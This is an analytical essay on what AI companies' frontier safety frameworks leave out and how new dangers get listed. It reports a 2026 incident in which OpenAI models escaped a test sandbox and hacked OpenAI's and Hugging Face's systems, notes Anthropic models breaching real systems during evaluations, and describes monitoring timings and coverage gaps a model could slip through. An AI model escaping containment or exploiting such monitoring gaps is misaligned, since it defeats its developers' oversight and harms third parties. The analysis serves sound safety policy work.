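A companion chatbot is always available, rarely shows boredom and often agrees with its user. A lonely person may come to prefer it to other people, and it may encourage a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. The harm happens to one person at a time, often in private, unlike the catastrophes in the companies' frameworks.

The total could still be large. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If these systems contributed to grave harm in one in 100,000 users, that would be 7,000 people, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe. I made up this rate for illustration, and nobody has a reliable one, but the example shows that the size of the harm alone doesn't rule this risk out.

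Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked a related risk, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, 20th out of 24 for severity. But it came eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. One possible reason is that a scale built around deaths and financial losses doesn't capture everything people care about.

Emotional dependence on AI gets more attention than most of the other dangers that the frameworks omit. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance outside its framework, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies it. National Technical Committee 260 lists emotional dependence on care and companion robots, along with psychological harm and confusion about who is responsible. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. But no company has promised to hold back a model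 if measured dependence reaches a set level.

### Surveillance and conventional weapons

States that want to watch everyone have usually lacked the staff to read every message and study every camera feed. AI can do much of that work cheaply. It can also help design conventional weapons, choose targets and fly drones. The companies' frameworks cover little of this, though Anthropic's automated-research category includes weapons development.

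The federal document counts don't show how much attention surveillance or autonomous weapons get, because each shares a category with other risks. The catalogue groups surveillance with disinformation, so a document only about deepfakes adds to the count for surveillance. It groups autonomous weapons with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a document only about hacking adds to the count for autonomous weapons. Even with 24 categories, the catalogue can make a neglected risk look covered.

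Other institutions have responsibilities here. Privacy regulators and courts can restrict surveillance, and the EU's AI Act bans some uses of facial recognition and limits others. Defence ministries have rules for their own weapons, and governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014.

The weakness is that the government is often the customer. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, which is where an abusive government would have the most freedom. International reports also tend to leave the subject out. The World Internet Conference acknowledged that military AI brings serious risks but excluded it from its analysis. An AI company could refuse to sell to a particular agency under its usage policy, but that is a business decision, which it can reverse without consulting its safety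 framework.

### Harm to AI systems themselves

Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, or have interests that people could violate. If some can, the harm could be very large, because a company can run millions of copies of a model and train it in whatever way improves its performance. People could cause this harm without malice or even noticing.

AI welfare is the clearest gap in the coverage studies. None of the 684 federal documents mentions it. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate it, but none of the ten areas of harm on their severity scale directly included AI systems. They told the experts to adapt the human and civil rights column, which the experts found difficult. When asked who was responsible, some experts considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to people. The researchers left the results out of their main charts, and the survey gives no useful estimate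 of how serious the risk is.

Some companies voluntarily work on the risk that AI systems themselves could be harmed. Anthropic, for example, has a research programme on model welfare and has given some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. But no company framework has a threshold for this risk, and California's definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm to people and property. One reason is that a threshold needs a measurement, and researchers don't agree on what would show that a system can be harmed. A model's reports of unhappiness may only repeat the kind of thing people write.

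No public body appears to have even a duty to investigate. An institution could have that duty before it had a duty to protect. For instance, it could review the evidence every year and advise companies on cheap precautions.

### Who has the job?

The table sorts the seven dangers by who publicly covers them. Some could belong in a different category. Classified government tests might cover conventional weapons, and the category for interacting agents depends heavily on one laboratory in Shanghai. Gradual loss of influence is the hardest to categorize, because several bodies monitor parts of it but nobody monitors all of it.

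| Who covers it | Risk | Partial coverage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company threshold, but governments test or study it | Emotional dependence and mental-health harm | British research, China's framework, California's chatbot law, some company tests | A level at which a company must hold back a model |
| No company threshold, but governments test or study it | Failures among interacting AI agents | Collusion tests in Shanghai, the EU code's list of tendencies | A duty to test different companies' agents together |
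| No company threshold or published government test, but another body watches it | Simultaneous failures in finance or infrastructure | Central banks, financial supervisors and other regulators | A duty on AI companies to look for shared weaknesses |
| No company threshold or published government test, but another body watches it | Surveillance and conventional weapons | Privacy regulators, courts, defence ministries, United Nations talks | An outside check on national-security uses |
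| No body has the job | A small group using AI to seize power | Anthropic's recommendations on insiders, general laws against coups | A duty to check whom the most capable models obey |
| No body has the job | Gradual loss of human influence and accumulating harms | Separate monitoring of jobs, skills and reliance on AI | Someone to combine the evidence and act on it |
| No body has the job | Harm to AI systems, if they can be harmed | Voluntary research by some companies | A duty to investigate whether harm is possible |

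## Does a shared list mean a shared blind spot?

A shared list creates a shared blind spot for some dangers, but probably not for most. Researchers outside the companies study many of the harms that the list leaves out, though their findings rarely affect whether a company releases a model. Some dangers are missing from almost everyone's tests because nobody can find them by testing a model in isolation.

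### How separate layers can fail together

Company tests, government tests and legal duties can back each other up, but only if they fail in different circumstances. If a company overlooks a danger, a government institute might find it, and if both overlook it, the law might still require someone to deal with it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" for this reason. But a danger that is missing from the company's list, the institute's list and the statute gets past all three, however good the tests for other dangers are.

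Engineers call this common-mode failure, meaning that one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. For example, a second emergency generator is little help if the same painter has clogged both with paint. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* traces the idea through decades of American reactor studies and reports that such failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable when needed.

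Nuclear plant operators often try to prove that a failure was isolated by pointing to small differences between the backup machines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objects that this overlooks shared causes, such as poor maintenance. The same objection applies to AI companies' frameworks. Their biology thresholds describe different attackers and baselines, but those differences don't make their lists of dangers independent if the companies all chose their categories the same way.

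### A worked example

Suppose five bodies each draw up a list, and each has a 30% chance of leaving off a particular danger. (These numbers are invented.) If they choose independently, the chance that all five leave it off is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five copy one list, and that otherwise they choose independently. When they copy, they all miss the danger whenever the original list does, which is 30% of the time. The chance that all five miss it is then:

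0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.15

That is about 15%, more than 60 times the figure for independent lists.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same argument about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. It concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

The same is true of lists. The table starts from the 15% case and makes one change at a time.

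| Change | Chance that every body misses the danger |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.1% |
| Five more bodies join and behave like the first five | 15.0% |
| Every list improves, so that each misses 20% of dangers instead of 30% | 10.0% |
| One outsider joins who never copies and misses half of all dangers | 7.6% |

In the example, adding the outsider helps more than adding five other bodies or improving the shared list, even though the outsider is the worst at spotting dangers.

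The example exaggerates in some ways. Companies usually copy only part of each other's work, and they have borrowed methods more than choices of which dangers to test for. A copied list may also be better than the one a small company would have written. And in the example every omission is a mistake, but a real company may have considered a danger and sensibly left it to someone else.

It is too optimistic in other ways. Bodies can miss the same danger without copying each other if some dangers are harder to spot. Suppose half the dangers are easy to spot and half are hard, and each body misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each body still misses 30% on average, but the chance that all five miss a danger is now 2.5%, ten times the figure for independent lists.

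Programmers can share blind spots even when they work separately. Knight and Leveson had programmers each write the same program, and the versions failed together more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also found substantial overlap in their failures. The repeat is weaker evidence about people, because AI models have much more in common with one another than programmers do.

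The example also counts a danger as caught once it is on anyone's list. In practice, it matters whose list it is on, because not every organization can hold back a model.

### The case for a short list

Companies have good reason to hesitate before adding twenty more categories. Few people have the expertise to judge, for example, whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus, and companies haven't finished the work on the dangers they already list. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped".

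But experts in different fields can't do each other's jobs. Moving a virologist from pathogen testing to a study of emotional dependence would achieve little, and a company can hire a psychologist without losing the virologist. The categories do compete for money, computing power and the attention of the executives who decide on releases. This competition is a strong argument against giving every danger a full set of thresholds and safeguards, but a weak one against paying a few people to study the dangers left out.

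A few thorough tests are also more useful than many shallow ones when the shallow ones are misleading, and many are. Of the 40 safety tests for AI agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refuses to do anything would get an excellent score on them. A company could add a dozen tests like these and claim to cover more dangers while learning very little about any of them.

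This defence works better for one company than for the whole industry. One company could develop threat models and tests for manipulation while another did the same for interacting agents, and they could then share that work. Each would still have to test its own models, since a rival's scores don't measure them. But working out what to test for is a large part of the job, and twelve companies don't all need to do it for the same three dangers.

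The best argument for a short list is that the worst harms should come first. The worked example counts every missed danger equally, but missing a pandemic would be far worse than missing a new kind of fraud. The Frontier Model Forum points out that governments also sort emergencies by severity. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

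I find this a convincing reason to spend most of the money on a few dangers, but a less convincing reason to leave the others out. Someone has to examine the other dangers to know that they are less serious, and most companies don't explain their exclusions. In a survey, experts rated concentrated power about as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks. A register with a catastrophic level also has lower levels where lesser emergencies can stay listed, but most company frameworks have no category for them.

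A common list should also make companies easier to compare, but so far it has done so only loosely, because companies use different tests and thresholds under the same heading. Results can depend on scoring even when the tests are the same. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, ran 18 models through questions from the same 19 public tests. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst response to a question instead of its average, and the change could alter the ranking. Companies would need to agree on tests and scoring to make their results comparable, and they could do that for a longer list too.

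Finally, other institutions can deal with some of the harms left off the list. For bank failures, privacy and discrimination, regulators and courts have powers and experience that an AI company lacks. This doesn't work when no institution has the job, as with a small group using AI to seize power, or when the responsible institution can't get the information it needs.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that many companies have broader policies for risks outside their frameworks. If those policies fill the gaps, what companies publish about their models should show signs of it.

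### Where the testing effort goes

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They rated how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0, for nothing on the subject, to 3, for enough detail that readers could understand the test and put its result in context.

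Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects. But developers' reports had also become less detailed on bias and environmental impact, which suggests that the companies could report more and chose not to. A company may test for something without publishing the result, so the study is a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they test.

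Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Offensive content got the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to fear of embarrassment.

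These interviews suggest that companies may neglect the same harms without copying each other, because they sell similar products to similar customers and so have similar reasons to neglect them. Dung and Mai include unwillingness to pay for safety among the problems that could make many safety techniques fail at once. That unwillingness could also keep dangers off many of the lists of what to test for.

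Popular public tests have nearly the opposite imbalance. The six that Prandi and colleagues examined had more than 56,000 questions on bias but very few on the dangers that companies list most often, with only 31 on hacking and 17 on CBRN weapons. They had none on self-replication or evading oversight.

About 96% of the bias questions came from a single test, which covers nine personal characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. If that test leaves out a kind of discrimination, any company that relies on the test will probably miss it too.

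Specialised public tests fill much of the gap on loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues had enough public tests to score models on all four of the EU code's risks, including loss of control. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* rates coverage of autonomy and control as moderate to high, but coverage of robustness, which includes whether an agent stays safe when its circumstances change slightly, as very low.

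Researchers divide along similar lines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and harms that AI already causes, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. The study found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the tensions between the two fields. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because most papers in any field ignore neighboring fields, and an AI model sorted the papers.

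*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found a similar split in who works with whom. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and a few people provided most of the links between the two fields.

All this is evidence against a single shared blind spot. The two communities worry about different things and seldom work together, so each can act as the outsider in the worked example. But only one of them has much influence over releases. If a university team finds that a new model is more biased than the last one, none of the leading companies' frameworks requires anyone to delay its release.

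Both sides leave out some dangers. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model after its release. The 2023 paper that proposed testing for nine dangerous capabilities left out structural risks for much the same reason. Researchers in both fields write about power and inequality, but a test of one model before launch can't measure them. These gaps share a cause, the method of testing, which would remain even if every company wrote its list from scratch.

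Neither community puts much effort into looking for unforeseen dangers. Of the 210 safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, only two looked for entirely unforeseen dangers, and only 72 specified which risks they did not cover. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the companies' frameworks scores near zero for commitments to identify unknown risks.

### Can existing safeguards catch dangers that nobody listed?

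Some safeguards built for listed dangers could also stop unlisted ones, which would make the omissions matter less. Good security protects a model from thieves whatever they plan to do with it, and a company that can delay a release because of biological weapons can delay it for any other reason. The table gives examples of what four common safeguards might catch and miss.

| Safeguard | Unlisted danger it could stop or reveal | Unlisted danger it would miss |
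|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | A foreign government stealing a model to spy on its citizens | An insider who already has access |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Someone asking for help with a blackmail campaign | Harm that comes from ordinary requests, such as setting prices or screening job applicants |
| Monitoring of users | Large numbers of users in distress, if someone looks for them | Anything people do with a downloaded copy of the model |
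| Power to delay a release | Any danger that someone notices in time | Harm that appears only after millions of people use the model |

Of these, monitoring is the most promising for finding new dangers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers study how people use their models after release and consult experts from fields outside their current lists. It says this helps uncover less obvious sources of extreme risk, but gives no example of a danger a company found this way.

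Whether a company notices a danger that isn't on its list depends largely on how it monitors use. An automated filter that looks for questions about pathogens won't flag someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day. An analyst who studies general patterns of use might notice that thousands of people do this, but someone with authority would then have to act, and nobody has promised to do so when the danger has no category or threshold.

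Testing for one danger sometimes reveals another. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the incident exposed a weakness in how the company contained its agents. Such discoveries are useful but most likely close to something testers were already examining. A hacking test won't reveal, for example, that voters are losing influence over their government.

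Safety training doesn't seem to carry over reliably from one danger to another either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared twelve models on four tests, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, and pressure to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Agreement between the tests' rankings of the models was only 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A model's resistance to one kind of harm was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the others, though four tests are too few to settle the matter.

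The scores that Emmerson and colleagues published suggest the same thing. Higher scores are safer, and seven of the nine companies did worst on harmful manipulation, which few frameworks include. Anthropic scored 85.7 on CBRN weapons and 59.8 on manipulation, and OpenAI scored 82.4 and 55.4. This pattern would make sense if companies put most of their effort into weapons and that work did little to improve safety in other areas. But the manipulation questions may have been harder, and listing a danger doesn't guarantee a good score. Google, the only one of these companies with a threshold for manipulation, scored 37.4 on it.

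## How can a danger that is on no list be noticed and added?

Companies and regulators have several ways to add a danger to a list, but the procedures designed for dangers nobody has named yet have not clearly produced a new category. More often, a danger has been added because outsiders built a test for it or lawmakers named it. Listing a danger also does little if nobody acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, 15 months after OpenAI had warned of something very similar in its own framework.

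### The search for unknown dangers

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI said that its four categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had chosen them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The idea is that a danger doesn't need its own category if it requires an ability that testers already measure. For example, a model that could rob banks by breaking into their computers would set off the cybersecurity tripwire even if nobody had listed bank robbery as a danger.

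Tripwires don't help with harms that require no unusual ability, such as many banks getting the same bad advice from one mediocre model.

OpenAI promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", dangers it could not envision. The company would follow new research, watch for misuse of its products, and keep asking whether a danger needed a category and how to grade it. Its Preparedness team, which also ran the tests, would monitor and forecast risks and report to the Safety Advisory Group.

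The April 2025 version replaced this search with a "holistic risk assessment". OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, industry bodies and the American government. It reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". The 2023 process gave staff the job of looking for new dangers, whereas this one is mainly a way to judge dangers that somebody has already raised. The five criteria for tracking also favour familiar dangers, because a newly noticed danger will rarely have both a clear causal path to mass harm and a test that measures it.

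A danger that fails the criteria can become a research category. OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings where feasible, and its Safety Advisory Group periodically considers whether the evidence justifies a change. But OpenAI set no deadline for that decision and didn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

The 2025 revision added one research category, sandbagging, that had no obvious counterpart in 2023. OpenAI has not said whether it found this category through its search for unknown unknowns. The company probably didn't need a special search, because Teun van der Weij and colleagues had published a paper on sandbagging in language models in 2024.

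It is unclear who at OpenAI would now look for dangers that are on no list. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Google's tracked capability levels, its lower tier of thresholds, should help it notice a growing danger sooner, but only in a category it already has. Google would need to add a category before these levels could help with a danger that is on no list.

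### How the companies score

The most detailed comparison of these procedures comes from Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on four parts of risk management: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The part on identifying risks asks whether a company:

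- covers the risks already known from research, and explains any it leaves out
- has a process for finding unknown risks, such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new kinds of harm instead of checking for a known one
- works out how each risk could lead to actual harm.

| Company | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
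| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

The companies did best on known risks, where OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they left out. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks. On this scale, 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 suggested that their red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a deliberate search.

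A company can't fix this by copying its rivals, because none of them has a good practice for identifying unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues calculated that even a framework that combined the best practice any company had adopted on each criterion would score only 47% for identifying risks.

The overall scores can hide this weakness because the four parts count equally. A framework that scored zero for identifying risks and full marks on the other three parts would still score 75%. Within each part, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be.

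A company with a low score may still look for unlisted dangers, because the researchers scored only what companies commit to in their frameworks. They gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red teaming that it described in 2022 but left out of its framework. Other raters using a wider range of evidence rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, so readers might treat that score with some caution. The scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

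Still, a promise matters more here than it does for a listed danger. Outsiders will notice a gap in a company's next report if it stops testing for biological weapons, but not if it stops looking for unknown dangers.

### A danger that OpenAI had written down

The July 2026 incident began during internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

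This danger was not on OpenAI's tracked list, but OpenAI knew about it. Long-range autonomy was a research category in its 2025 framework. Under cybersecurity, OpenAI also warned that models combining hacking skill with long-range autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitors that confine them. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks.

The danger appeared again in May 2026, two months before the July incident, when OpenAI's legal document included "evading the controls of a model developer" in its definition of loss of control. The incident seems to fit that definition, since the models evaded OpenAI's controls. But the document mostly covers models the company has released, and the tiers for this kind of loss of control were still exploratory.

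OpenAI had identified the danger but was not monitoring the model that caused it. In August, the company explained that it had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

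A system that gives the closest attention to the models its staff expect to be dangerous fails on the models that surprise them. Monitoring fewer models would save money if surprises were rare, but Pachocki himself said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected".

Even if long-range autonomy had been a tracked category, the required safeguards might not have helped much. At the High level, OpenAI's duties mostly begin when it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company, and this was a test. Critical safeguards apply during development, but only once OpenAI recognises or forecasts that a model is Critical. A company that underestimated the model's abilities could easily have placed it below that threshold too. The main benefit would have come from earlier testing. A tracked category needs regular tests and a threshold, and a good test of autonomy might have corrected the underestimate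 before anyone gave the model a hacking task.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure may lead another to check its records, which makes public reporting more useful than a private investigation.

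### What OpenAI changed, and what it has not yet published

OpenAI's new monitoring system looks for kinds of behaviour, including unauthorized access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

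A monitor that looks for unauthorized access has an advantage over a list of dangers, because it might catch a model that was trying to steal money, copy itself or do something nobody had thought of. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, enough that a company would want to limit its use.

OpenAI still decides partly by ability which models to monitor. It monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and it added monitoring for Astra whenever that model uses tools. Because Sol is less capable than Astra, the threshold leaves room for error in judging a model's ability. But a model that OpenAI wrongly placed below Sol could still escape monitoring, for much the same reason as before.

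OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching the critical thresholds it set out. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the breach.

The rewrite was arguably already late. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still applying the old version when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026. Four weeks later, OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for safety documentation during training.

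OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December, so outsiders cannot tell which dangers it will list or whether it will track long-range autonomy. The best clue is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, which organises safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

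If the new framework follows that structure, OpenAI would depend less on having the right list of dangers, because a sandbox confines a model whatever the model does. But even with stages, OpenAI would still need someone to identify which harms to look for after release, when millions of people are using the product as intended.

### What the law makes companies do

The EU's code of practice requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. In principle, this is the strongest of the formal procedures. The code also requires a risk tier for each risk a company identifies, so a company that finds a fifth risk must do more than study it.

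The results so far are disappointing. The risk assessment that OpenAI describes in its legal document produced exactly the four categories in the code, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers the same four. Both companies may have looked hard and found nothing else, but neither has published a list of the risks it considered and rejected.

OpenAI has promised to reassess the framework it wrote to comply with California's law at least once every 12 months, taking account of new capabilities, legal changes and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The law took effect in January 2026, so the first reassessment is due by about the start of 2027. OpenAI has to present material changes to two boards or board committees and publish its reasons within 30 days of the update.

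OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems, preparedness, security and compliance, the general counsel, and senior executives to propose changes to it. Other employees can complain that OpenAI has violated the framework or carried it out badly, but this doesn't give them a right to propose adding a missing danger, and outsiders have no right to do either.

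More people can report incidents. OpenAI may learn of one from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Its staff investigate the cause and impact, fix the underlying problem, and check whether California's law or another rule requires them to report it to the authorities. Writing a retrospective is optional, and nothing requires staff to ask whether the incident belongs to a category missing from the list.

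Incident reports are much better at revealing sudden dangers that leave evidence, such as a break-in, than gradual ones, such as widespread emotional dependence. A regulator could partly address this by asking companies to report patterns of complaints as well as individual events.

### What outside testers can add

Outside testers have a better record than most of these procedures, mainly because of ARC Evals' work on self-replication. Its researchers had a danger in mind and a way to measure it, so Anthropic had something concrete to adopt.

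Companies often ask outsiders to test for dangers that are already on the list. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI works with outside evaluators when it thinks a release needs deeper testing of the tracked categories. An evaluator with this assignment might correct a score for biology but would have little reason to report a danger outside those categories.

A newer arrangement may give outsiders a wider view. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, a way to resolve disputes, and publication.

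Access to employees could matter as much as access to the models. An engineer may know that a monitor doesn't cover certain runs, which a test of the model would not reveal. This kind of gap contributed to the July incident. But these assessors will mostly study whether models behave as intended and whether controls work, so they are less likely to notice a harm caused by a model that is behaving as intended.

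### Which routes have worked

The last column below counts only additions that companies have made public.

| Route | Who can start it | What has to follow | Categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 search for unknown unknowns | OpenAI's own staff | An assessment of whether to add a category | None that OpenAI credits to the search |
| OpenAI's research categories | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Research and periodic reviews, with no deadline for a decision | None promoted to the tracked list |
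| Google's tracked capability levels | Google | Earlier attention to a danger already listed | None |
| The EU code's duty to look beyond its four risks | Companies that sign | Assessment and a risk tier | None at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| A law or code that names a danger | Lawmakers and regulators | Assessment by every company it binds | Harmful manipulation, in OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents |
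| Incident reports | Staff, users, regulators or journalists | Investigation, and a report to the authorities if the law requires one | None yet, although OpenAI promised a rewrite |
| Outside testers | Testers to whom a company gives access | Nothing, unless the company has agreed to it | Self-replication, at Anthropic in 2023 |

Two successes are too few to establish a firm rule, and neither was complete, since Anthropic later replaced its replication threshold and OpenAI still has no tiers for manipulation. Google added manipulation to its main framework, which suggests that a company can also add a danger largely by itself.

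In all three cases, someone had already described the danger well enough for a company to act on it. If a danger has no test or legal definition, it can be found only through the companies' own searches, which are the weakest route. The danger that a small group will use AI to seize power is especially hard to add, because the people who would approve the new category may be the ones it is meant to restrain.
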